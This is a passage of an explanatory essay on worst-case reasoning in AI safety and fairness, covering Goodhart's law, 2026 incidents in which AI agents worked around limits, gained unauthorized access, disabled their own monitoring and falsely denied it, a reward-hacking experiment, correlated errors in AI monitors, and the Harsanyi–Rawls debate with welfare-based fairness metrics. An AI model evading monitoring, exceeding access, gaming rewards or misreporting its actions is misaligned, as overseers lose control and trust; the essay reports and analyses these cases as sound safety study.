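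Another reason to assume the worst is to find a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, alignment researchers sometimes assume that they will have no tools for seeing inside a model.

Researchers may also want to work where they can make the most difference. Suppose progress on safety moves the chance of success along an S-shaped logistic curve. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same progress helps about 25 times as much in the first case. Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should therefore prepare for a more dangerous world than they expect. If they put it at 90%, the argument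 counts against worst-case thinking, because they should prepare for a safer world than they expect.

Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will infiltrate the staff who label training data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 39%. His last reason is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

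These reasons call for different answers to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched. A cryptographer can agree that probably nobody is listening and still assume an eavesdropper. A researcher worried about many small risks can agree that each is unlikely. But someone who believes a hostile system is searching for gaps should reject the complaint, because the search makes an otherwise rare failure likely.

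### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In its mildest form, the law needs only chance. Suppose a model's test score *M* is its true quality *V* plus a random error, and that quality and error follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

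$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid M=m]=\frac{m}{2}$$

so on average half of any high score is luck. The best score among 1,000 models would be about 4.6, but the expected quality of the model that got it would be only about 2.3. A developer who chose that model would be disappointed, but would still have a much better model than average.

Selection does more harm when some models get high scores by fooling the grader. Suppose one model in 1,000 is useless but gets the top score this way. A developer who keeps the highest scorer has about a 1% chance of keeping a useless model after testing ten, and is almost certain to keep one after testing 10,000.

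This developer means no harm, but selecting on the score works much like a hostile search. If the score has a flaw, training will favour policies that exploit it, however rare they were at the start. This makes Shlegeris's first two reasons harder to tell apart.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from that February. During training, a model added excessive disclaimers and caveats, which kept earning it a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

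### Benign and malign failures

A flawed score can lead to dangerous behaviour as well as nuisances like excessive disclaimers. In 2018 Paul Christiano distinguished *benign* failures, in which a system performs badly in a situation it can't handle, from *malign* failures, in which it remains competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. A mole model that misreads a blurred photograph is an example of a benign failure. A failure would be malign if an AI agent, told to reduce a clinic's count of missed melanomas, deleted the records of patients who came back with cancer.

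Benign failures can still be catastrophic when the stakes are high, and an attacker can exploit them. But unlike malign failures, they don't systematically work against human values. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but he was more hopeful about eliminating malign ones.

He also warned that the distinction isn't always clear. Suppose developers predict what people want and get it slightly wrong, and a program then searches every possible strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. The original mistake was incompetence, but the search turns it into competent work towards the wrong goal.

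### What AI agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 are hard to place on either side of this line. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and systems, with minimal impact. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish a task within its limits and worked around a limit instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence. The cases the report describes in detail arose during harmless work such as web searches and data collection.

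The same month, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation yet.

OpenAI's use of "benign" differs from Christiano's. An agent that finds a way around a restriction is competent, so its failure isn't benign in his sense. The agent's goal matters more. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and misjudged its permissions, but if training has taught it to pursue high scores, they may only change which rule it breaks. The false denial is harder to explain as diligence, although models also misreport their own actions by mistake.

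Anthropic examined four more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The evidence on Claude's motives is mixed. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false. Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal evidence. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

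The measured rate of such incidents depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found these four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only the 141,000 or so transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times higher. The higher rate is consistent with optimization pressure, since Anthropic says that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. But the tests also instructed Claude to attack something, which would raise the rate regardless of what Claude had learned in training.

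An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence, because it changed the training and observed the effect. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding it for success. The researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

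The experiment involved much more cheating than normal training does. When Anthropic froze changes to its regular training tasks for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of the tasks, though some of these were merely broken. The company suspects that remaining flaws in its training contributed to the real incidents, but doesn't think cheating was the only cause.

Christiano has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. In November he added that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Anthropic's experiment supports the mechanism he described but provides little evidence about takeover, because its model was trying to succeed at particular tasks. Cases closer to a takeover exist mainly in simulations. Anthropic has described some in which a model acted against the user's instructions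 for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model.

### Failures without an adversary

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explained how people can be seriously harmed without anyone intending it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats Sandy can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she faces homelessness. Everyone she dealt with may have followed the law and treated her decently. Young calls this *structural injustice*, in which ordinary rules and individually acceptable choices combine to put a whole category of people at risk.

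The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a decision based on an accurate prediction can still add to an earlier wrong. A life insurer that charges victims of domestic violence more may be predicting their risk correctly, but the risk exists because somebody wronged them, and the higher price makes them worse off again. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice* and treats it as a reason against a decision, though other reasons can outweigh it.

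An engineer who looks only for errors won't find this kind of harm, because the insurer's prediction may be accurate. The hospital algorithm also predicted costs well, but it passed on the effects of past underspending on Black patients.

### Failed by every system

People can sometimes escape an unfair decision by going elsewhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Kline and colleagues that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by a biased firm can therefore apply to a less biased one. Applying elsewhere helps less if both firms use the same software. By 2021, some 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor of hiring tools.

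*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) calls the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. Bommasani and colleagues study a possible result, *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get a bad outcome from every system they deal with. For *k* systems, their measure is

$$H=\frac{\Pr[\text{all }k\text{ systems fail the same person}]}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr[\text{system }i\text{ fails a person}]}$$

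The numerator is the observed rate at which every system fails the same person, and the denominator is the rate expected if the systems' failures were independent.

Suppose three employers assess the same 10,000 qualified applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all three reject about 10 applicants, and *H* is 1. If they use identical software, all three reject the same 1,000 applicants, and *H* is 100. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference by checking its own system.

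To test whether shared training data raises *H*, Bommasani and colleagues used datasets that included German credit records and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether somebody had a job or health insurance. In one version the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other each model learned from separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised *H*, with some exceptions, although the error rates were nearly identical. The comparison matters because *H* can also exceed 1 when some people are hard for any model to predict.

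Sharing a model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to recognize earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected the adapted models' failures to overlap more than those of models trained from scratch, but the models trained from scratch had the higher *H*. They suggest that those models had learned the quirks of a single set of photographs. In both image and language tasks, *H* was higher when they trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged shared model than when they retrained the whole model.

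The census results only partly support a link with structural disadvantage. *H* was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1. Shared data made the models fail the same people, but those people did not belong mainly to particular racial groups. Fairness researchers who compare only groups could miss these people. The experiments also didn't include real hiring decisions, and some people will be rejected everywhere if there are more applicants than jobs.

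Later work suggests that buying from different companies may not avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

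This matters to safety researchers too, because companies use some AI models to monitor others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A monitor with the same blind spots as the model it checks leaves the gaps that a hostile model would look for.

### What happens after a fix

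Optimization pressure should produce failures wherever a search can exploit them, including on unusual inputs that ordinary tests don't contain. Structural disadvantage should produce failures in everyday use, among people whom earlier institutions served badly, and different systems should often fail the same people.

The two kinds of failure also respond differently to repair. If the mole model's developers block the pattern that disguises melanomas, an insurance applicant with something to hide can look for another pattern, so the failure may soon return in a different form. If they also collect more photographs of dark-skinned patients, and the error rate for that group falls from 12% to 3%, nobody has a reason to push it up again. But if another company trains its own model on photographs from the original clinics, that model will probably make more errors on the same group.

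If the only problem is that most policies are bad, training a new model is another draw at the same odds, so developers who can recognize a bad policy can keep retraining until they get a good one. That strategy can backfire when an optimizer is at work, because repeated selection also favours policies that merely look good to the developers.

Persistence alone therefore doesn't show which cause is responsible. By spring 2026, Anthropic was finding cheating and misconfigured tasks faster than it could fix them. That could mean its models were finding new ways to cheat as the company closed old ones, but the company was also creating training tasks faster than ever. A better test would be to keep the same set of tasks, repair their known flaws and see whether new kinds of cheating appear.

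The two problems also have different remedies. Adding failed cases to a test helps only a little against optimization pressure, because the search can move on to other cases. It is usually better to remove what the search is rewarded for finding, as Anthropic tried to do by repairing its tasks, or to design a system that depends on fewer assumptions. Remedies for structural disadvantage include predicting something other than past spending, collecting data from people institutions have neglected, and letting applicants appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the same software.

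Employers could also deliberately use different systems, even if some are less accurate. This need not make their decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms competing for the same applicants can make worse hires on average if they all adopt the more accurate algorithm, because they then all make the same mistakes.

### When attackers choose their victims

Both reasons apply when an attacker looks for the people with the least protection. In the United States, some fraudsters sell immigrants worthless legal help under the title *notario*, which in much of Latin America means a highly trained lawyer. The fraudsters profit from disadvantages their victims already have. Victims may not know how the American system works, and those without legal status may be afraid to report the crime.

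AI can make such targeting easier on a large scale. Suppose a bank's fraud detector misses 2% of fraudulent payments from most customers but 10% from recent immigrants, who make up a tenth of customers and have short banking histories. A fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts on random customers succeeds about 28 times, 10 of them against recent immigrants. If the fraudster works out that the bank protects recent immigrants worst and makes all 1,000 attempts on them, about 100 succeed. Their losses rise tenfold, although neither of the detector's error rates has changed.

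The bank's overall miss rate before the targeting, 2.8%, was a poor guide to what would happen, and even the 10% rate for immigrants didn't show how many attempts they would face. A security engineer and a fairness researcher would both recommend lowering the miss rate for immigrants. If the bank cut it to 2%, about 20 of a thousand attempts would succeed, whichever customers the fraudster targeted.

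## Average utility or the worst-off: Harsanyi against Rawls

Helping the worst-off is easy to defend when nobody else loses by it. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about what to do when others do lose. In the best-known version of this dispute, the economist John Harsanyi argued that a society should aim for the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls argued that its institutions should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. (Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is for a person, so higher is better, the opposite of a loss.)

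Harsanyi and Rawls used the same thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor in it, or which talents they will have. Rawls called this condition the *veil of ignorance* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It stops people from favouring themselves. Harsanyi had published a version in 1953, four years before Rawls first did.

### An equal chance of being anyone

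Harsanyi introduced the idea in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953) and restated it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of Rawls's book. A wealthy man who prefers capitalism because it made him wealthy is expressing a personal preference. Harsanyi would call the man's preference moral only if the man chose between systems as though he had the same chance of being anyone in each.

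In a society of *n* people, that chance is 1/*n* for each position. Harsanyi assumed that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the utility of person *i* in society *x*, the chooser's expected utility is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\,u_i(x)=\frac{u_1(x)+\dots+u_n(x)}{n}$$

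This is the society's average utility, so the chooser picks the society where the average is highest.

The chooser has to judge each position by the tastes of the person in it. Whether a diet of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory depends on whether they like fish. Harsanyi admitted that people often get such comparisons between people wrong, but pointed out that they make them all the time, for instance when deciding which friend most needs their help.

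### The aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion without a veil. His aggregation theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three assumptions, for a fixed population, roughly as follows:

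- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person obeys them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows the outcome).

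The theorem proves that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,u_i(x)$$

If swapping two people's levels of well-being makes no moral difference, we can put everyone's utility on the same scale and give it equal weight. Ranking outcomes by the sum of these utilities is the same as ranking them by the average, because the population is fixed.

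Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. If *V* is the overall value of an outcome, and two coconuts have a value of 0, then

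$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry})=\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut})+\tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Doubling both sides shows that pleasing both people is worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone, so treating them alike adds no value.

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it justified utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote his view that it remains "primarily a representation theorem", a proof that a ranking can be written as a sum of certain numbers. Those numbers, the utilities, represent how good gambles are for a person, and they need not rise in proportion to well-being. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while a person with 10 and a person with 0 have a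 total of about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal pair.

Getting from the theorem to utilitarianism requires the further premise that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, so that a coin toss for double or nothing is exactly as good as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first. Greaves instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory supplied one. On that view, Harsanyi made utilitarianism more precise rather than replacing it with a different theory.

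### Rawls's case for maximin

Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people don't know the probability of ending up in any particular position. Rawls agreed that equal probabilities would be the reasonable choice if people had to assign any, but he objected to assigning them without evidence. He also assumed that the choosers care little for gains above a minimum they can secure, and that some alternatives could leave them in a position nobody could accept, such as slavery. Under these conditions, he thought it reasonable to follow maximin and pick the option whose worst outcome is best. *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) notes that Rawls did not recommend maximin for decisions in general.

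Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, whereas Rawls's *difference principle* is a rule for distributing goods. Under the difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The principle applies to a society's basic institutions, and only once they secure equal liberties and fair opportunities. It compares typical members of social groups by their income and other all-purpose means, not by their utility. In the version that Shenoy and Martin describe, if two arrangements are equally good for the worst-off group, the better one is whichever is better for the next-worst-off group, and so on up.

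Rawls added to the confusion by also calling his distributive rule a maximin criterion. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insisted that this criterion and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things", and set out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule.

### Two societies of three people

Suppose people must choose between a society where all three members have a utility of 4 and one where they have 3, 9 and 12. For simplicity, the table applies both rules to utilities. Its other rows vary the numbers for the unequal society.

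| Equal society | Unequal society | Averages | Lowest utilities | Highest average | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | (3, 9, 12) | 4 and 8 | 4 and 3 | Unequal | Equal |
| (4, 4, 4) | (3.99, 900, 1,200) | 4 and 701.3 | 4 and 3.99 | Unequal | Equal |
| (4, 4, 4) | (−20, 16, 17) | 4 and 4.3 | 4 and −20 | Unequal | Equal |

In the first row, Harsanyi's chooser accepts a one-in-three chance of losing 1 for a two-in-three chance of gaining at least 5. Maximin is at least arguable here, but in the second row it requires giving up enormous gains for two people to spare the third a loss of 0.01, and it would require this even if a million people stood to gain. In the third row, maximizing the average seems more worrying, because it gives one person a terrible life to raise the average by a third of a point.

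Rawls's assumptions would change the numbers. If people care little for anything above 4, the two better positions in the first row can't be worth 9 and 12 to them. They might be worth 4.1 and 4.2. The unequal society's average would then be about 3.8, and both rules would select the equal society. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives sensible advice only when expected utility gives nearly the same advice. Similarly, if −20 understates how terrible the worst life in the third row is, Harsanyi would say the number should be lower.

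### The exchange of 1974 and 1975

Harsanyi's best-known counterexample is a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York, where you live, and an excellent job in Chicago, which you would have to fly to. Since the plane might crash, under maximin you must take the dull job, however small the risk. Suppose death has a utility of 0, the dull job 90 and the excellent job 100. Someone maximizing expected utility would fly if the chance of a crash were below 10%, but someone following maximin would refuse even if it were one in a trillion. Maximin would also rule out crossing a street, since that carries some risk of death.

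Harsanyi gives other examples against the difference principle. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient would benefit far more. He makes the same point about a choice between educating a gifted student who longs to study mathematics and training a severely disabled person who would gain very little from it.

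Rawls replied in 1974, before the review appeared in print, that he had never meant the maximin criterion for small-scale choices such as how a doctor should treat patients. "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle," he wrote. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He argued that a government faces the doctor's problem on a scale of hundreds of thousands of people when it divides its health budget between patients who would benefit greatly and patients who would benefit little. He also asked how many people had to be involved before moral principles were supposed to change.

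Harsanyi is right that size alone can't matter. A defender of Rawls could say that the important difference is between a single decision and institutions that shape a person's whole life and are hard to leave. The difference principle also measures advantage by income and opportunities, so it doesn't automatically count the cancer patient as worse off. That answers the example but raises another problem, because a theory of justice should account for illness and disability.

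Neither theory easily explains how much people should save for later generations. Harsanyi pointed out that the difference principle seems to require no saving, since technology will probably make later generations richer anyway. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the choosers care about their descendants. But the usual utilitarian calculation can require people to save more than half of national income, which Harsanyi also considered unacceptable. He thought more realistic estimates of how much later generations would benefit could lower that figure.

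### Whether some risks are never worth taking

The job example depends on an axiom of expected utility theory called continuity. Continuity means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C, as long as the chance of C is small enough. Daskal considers this axiom the heart of the disagreement. A follower of Rawls could reject it and hold that no gain is worth any risk of losing one's basic freedoms.

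Daskal argues that this move might protect some basic liberties but can't save the difference principle. A society could rule out the intolerable outcomes by guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum, and the danger of an intolerable life would then be no reason to put the worst-off first in every later decision.

Harsanyi also rejected the idea that choosers can do without probabilities. Suppose you can take one of two bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely as the other. Harsanyi argued that people who follow maximin likewise act as though they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person in whichever society they choose.

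Even so, people could not learn from evidence that they have an equal chance of being anyone. Harsanyi suggested that the equal chance could instead express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. This answers the complaint about missing evidence, but it makes the veil a much weaker argument for average utility, because equal weight is then a premise of the argument.

### From possible outcomes to actual people

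The rules that Rawls and Harsanyi applied to justice were originally rules for choosing when you don't know which state of the world is the real one. Peres (2021) traces Rawls's rule to the statistician Abraham Wald and Harsanyi's to Laplace's principle of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one.

Behind the veil of ignorance, people choose how to distribute goods without knowing which member of the society they will be. Each member is then a possible state, and (3, 9, 12) is a gamble with three outcomes. A rule for weighing states is therefore also a rule for weighing people. Equal probabilities give everyone equal weight, while maximin gives all the weight to the worst-off person.

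The dispute is about whether that step is legitimate. Only one outcome of a gamble happens, but all three members of the society exist. A gambler who ends up with 3 had a chance of getting 12, whereas the person who has 3 in the actual society never had that chance, and other people enjoy the 9 and the 12. Rawls objected that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons.

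This objection also counts against deriving the difference principle from maximin, which may be why Rawls was keen to separate them. The job example is then a much weaker objection to his theory of justice, because it concerns risks that a person takes for his own benefit. The antibiotic example is no weaker, because it involves two people with competing claims.

Harsanyi's theorem relies on gambles, though it doesn't treat people as states. In the fruit example, one coin toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, and the other always leaves one of them disappointed. Someone who cares about equality can deny that the two tosses are equally good, even though each person has the same chances in both, but must then give up the ex ante Pareto principle.

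Peter Diamond's objection concerns fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob would benefit equally from the only available kidney. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, so expected utility theory implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. His objection targets the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery between two equally good prospects is no better than either. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, credits Diamond with starting this line of criticism in 1967.

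A utilitarian can reply that losing a fair toss is a better outcome for Bob than being passed over without a toss. This reply keeps the axiom but requires the description of each outcome to include how it came about. The example also suggests that people differ from states of the world, because only people can be owed a fair chance.

### Rules between the average and the minimum

*Prioritarianism* holds that a gain in well-being matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its name. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's well-being. If the numbers in the first row of the table measure well-being, the equal society scores 6 and the unequal society about 8.2, so this version ranks the unequal society higher, as the average does.

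Other versions give the worst-off more priority. One family of rules, for positive levels of well-being *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, ranks societies by

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{w_i^{\,k}}$$

where a higher *k* means more priority. The unequal society still ranks higher when *k* is 3, but the equal society overtakes it when *k* is 4. As *k* increases further, the rule approaches maximin. The choice between Harsanyi and Rawls is therefore partly a matter of degree.

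Giving priority to the worse-off can conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives the winner 9 and the loser 0. The toss gives each an expected utility of 4.5, so both prefer it. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of their utilities scores the certain option at 4 and either result of the toss at 3, and so chooses the certain option against both their preferences. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) note in *Fair Utilitarianism* that criteria of this kind violate the ex ante Pareto principle.

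The conflict disappears if 4, 9 and 0 are levels of well-being and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann and Bob then each expect a utility of 1.5 from the toss, compared with 2 for certain, so they turn it down themselves. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, how cautious people should be about their own well-being determines how much priority the worse-off should have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this link the theorem's lasting contribution.

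The philosopher Lara Buchak instead changes how a cautious person treats probabilities. Her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. For the society with utilities of 3, 9 and 12, this gives

$$3+r\!\left(\tfrac23\right)(9-3)+r\!\left(\tfrac13\right)(12-9)$$

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the value is 8, the ordinary average. For a more cautious person with *r*(*p*) = *p*², it is 6, which is still higher than the equal society's 4. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>5</sup> it falls to about 3.8, and if *r* is zero for anything short of certainty, the rule becomes maximin. Buchak thinks people should be cautious when they choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Behind the veil, that caution gives extra weight to people who rank lower in a society, however well off they are in absolute terms.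 Like Diamond, she gives up the independence axiom.

With so many rules available, decision theory alone seems unlikely to settle the dispute. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men were modelling different moral ideals. Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. On this reading, neither made a technical mistake. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* also finds neither side decisive, because the case for maximin isn't compelling and adding up utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require people to maximize.

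### What groups chose in the laboratory

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) studied how people would choose to distribute income without knowing their own position. They report 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students learned about four principles: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average income, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In most of the experiments, the group then had to agree on one principle, and the researchers paid each student according to an income drawn at random from a distribution that satisfied that principle.

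Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximize the lowest income and ten chose to maximize the average. About three-quarters chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum. In their discussions, the students worried about people starving, but also about removing the incentive to work. North American groups set minimums that averaged between about $10,000 and $11,300 a year, close to the poverty line used in the experiments. Polish groups set theirs at almost $20,000. Later experiments in which people chose behind a veil also found little support for Rawls. Teng, Yang and Wang cite two in which 13.7% and 9% of participants followed the difference principle.

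The results are less damaging to Harsanyi than they look. He wanted to maximize average utility, but the students were choosing among incomes. An extra dollar usually adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's, so someone maximizing expected utility might well give up some average income for a guaranteed minimum. The popular principle was also the most flexible. A group could set the minimum so low that it made no difference, or so high that only the option with the highest lowest income would meet it.

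Rawls could object that nobody in a laboratory risks slavery or destitution, so the experiments left out the intolerable outcomes that made maximin reasonable in his argument. But the students' reasons also fit a distinction made by the philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote. Hare argued that insuring against calamity, as people do when they insure their houses against fire, is different from making the worst outcome as good as possible. In the 1990s Rawls accepted that a reasonable liberal view could replace the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum, although he still preferred his own principle.

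## Average and maximin welfare in fairness metrics and preference training

AI researchers have turned Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules into formulas that a computer can optimize. They use these formulas mainly to score how fairly a model treats people and to train language models on the preferences of people who disagree.

### Scoring predictions by welfare

Most fairness metrics check whether groups are equal on some measure, such as error rate. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, instead ask which model people would choose if they knew only that it would make decisions about them. Each person receives a *benefit* that depends on how the model's prediction compares with what the person deserved. In their yes-or-no experiments, people the model wrongly turns down get 0, people it judges correctly get 1, and people it wrongly favours get 1.5. The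 model's score is

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\,\alpha}\qquad (0<\alpha<1)$$

where *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is the benefit of person *i*. The lower α is, the more a gain counts when it goes to someone who has little. Although the paper invokes Rawls, the score follows Harsanyi's version of the veil.

In one example, model A gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A metric that rewards only equality favours A. Maximin also favours A, because A has the higher minimum. But D gives one person only 0.02 less than A does, and gives the other four between 0.1 and 0.5 more. With α at 0.5, D scores 0.996 and A scores 0.894.

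To train a model this way, an engineer minimizes the usual loss while keeping *W* above a chosen floor. Heidari and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS reoffending data and on data about crime in different communities. Higher floors reduced inequality but also accuracy, especially when α was low. The models met the highest floors largely by raising everyone's predictions. At the extreme, every defendant would get the favourable prediction. *W* doesn't penalize this because it includes only the welfare of the people being judged, not of anyone they might harm.

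### From the average to the minimum

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, by Cyrus Cousins, works with a family of welfare measures called power means:

$$M_p(s;w)=\Big(\sum_{i} w_i\,s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the utility of group *i*, which must be positive, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight, such as its share of the population. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the average. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest utility. For the earlier society with utilities of 3, 9 and 12, a *p* of −1 gives 3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/12), or about 5.7, which is between the average of 8 and the minimum of 3.

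For losses, *p* rises from 1 instead, and the result approaches the highest loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, model X had a lower average error rate than model Y (3.8% against 5.1%) but served group B much worse. At *p* = 2, X scores 6.6% and Y still scores about 5.1%, so even mild priority for the worse-served group changes the choice from X to Y.

Cousins also presents the veil as a game. A player called the Dæmon designs a world, and an adversary called the Angel decides which inhabitant the Dæmon will become. The Angel always picks the worst position, so the Dæmon's best strategy is to follow the maximin rule and make that position as good as possible. Limiting the Angel's power produces milder rules. If the Angel had to choose at random, the Dæmon would maximize the average. If the Angel could put at most a 50% chance on any one person, then in the world with utilities of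 3, 9 and 12 it would split the chances evenly between the 3 and the 9, and the world would be worth 6 to the Dæmon.

The game has the same structure as the general worst-case formula, with the Angel's permitted probabilities as the uncertainty set. But Cousins warns that robustness and fairness are different. Maximin also follows, without an adversary, from the assumption that moving utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one is always good, however much is lost in the transfer.

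*From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) examined the trade-off between average and minimum welfare on several real datasets and found that more complex models could improve both.

### Levelling down

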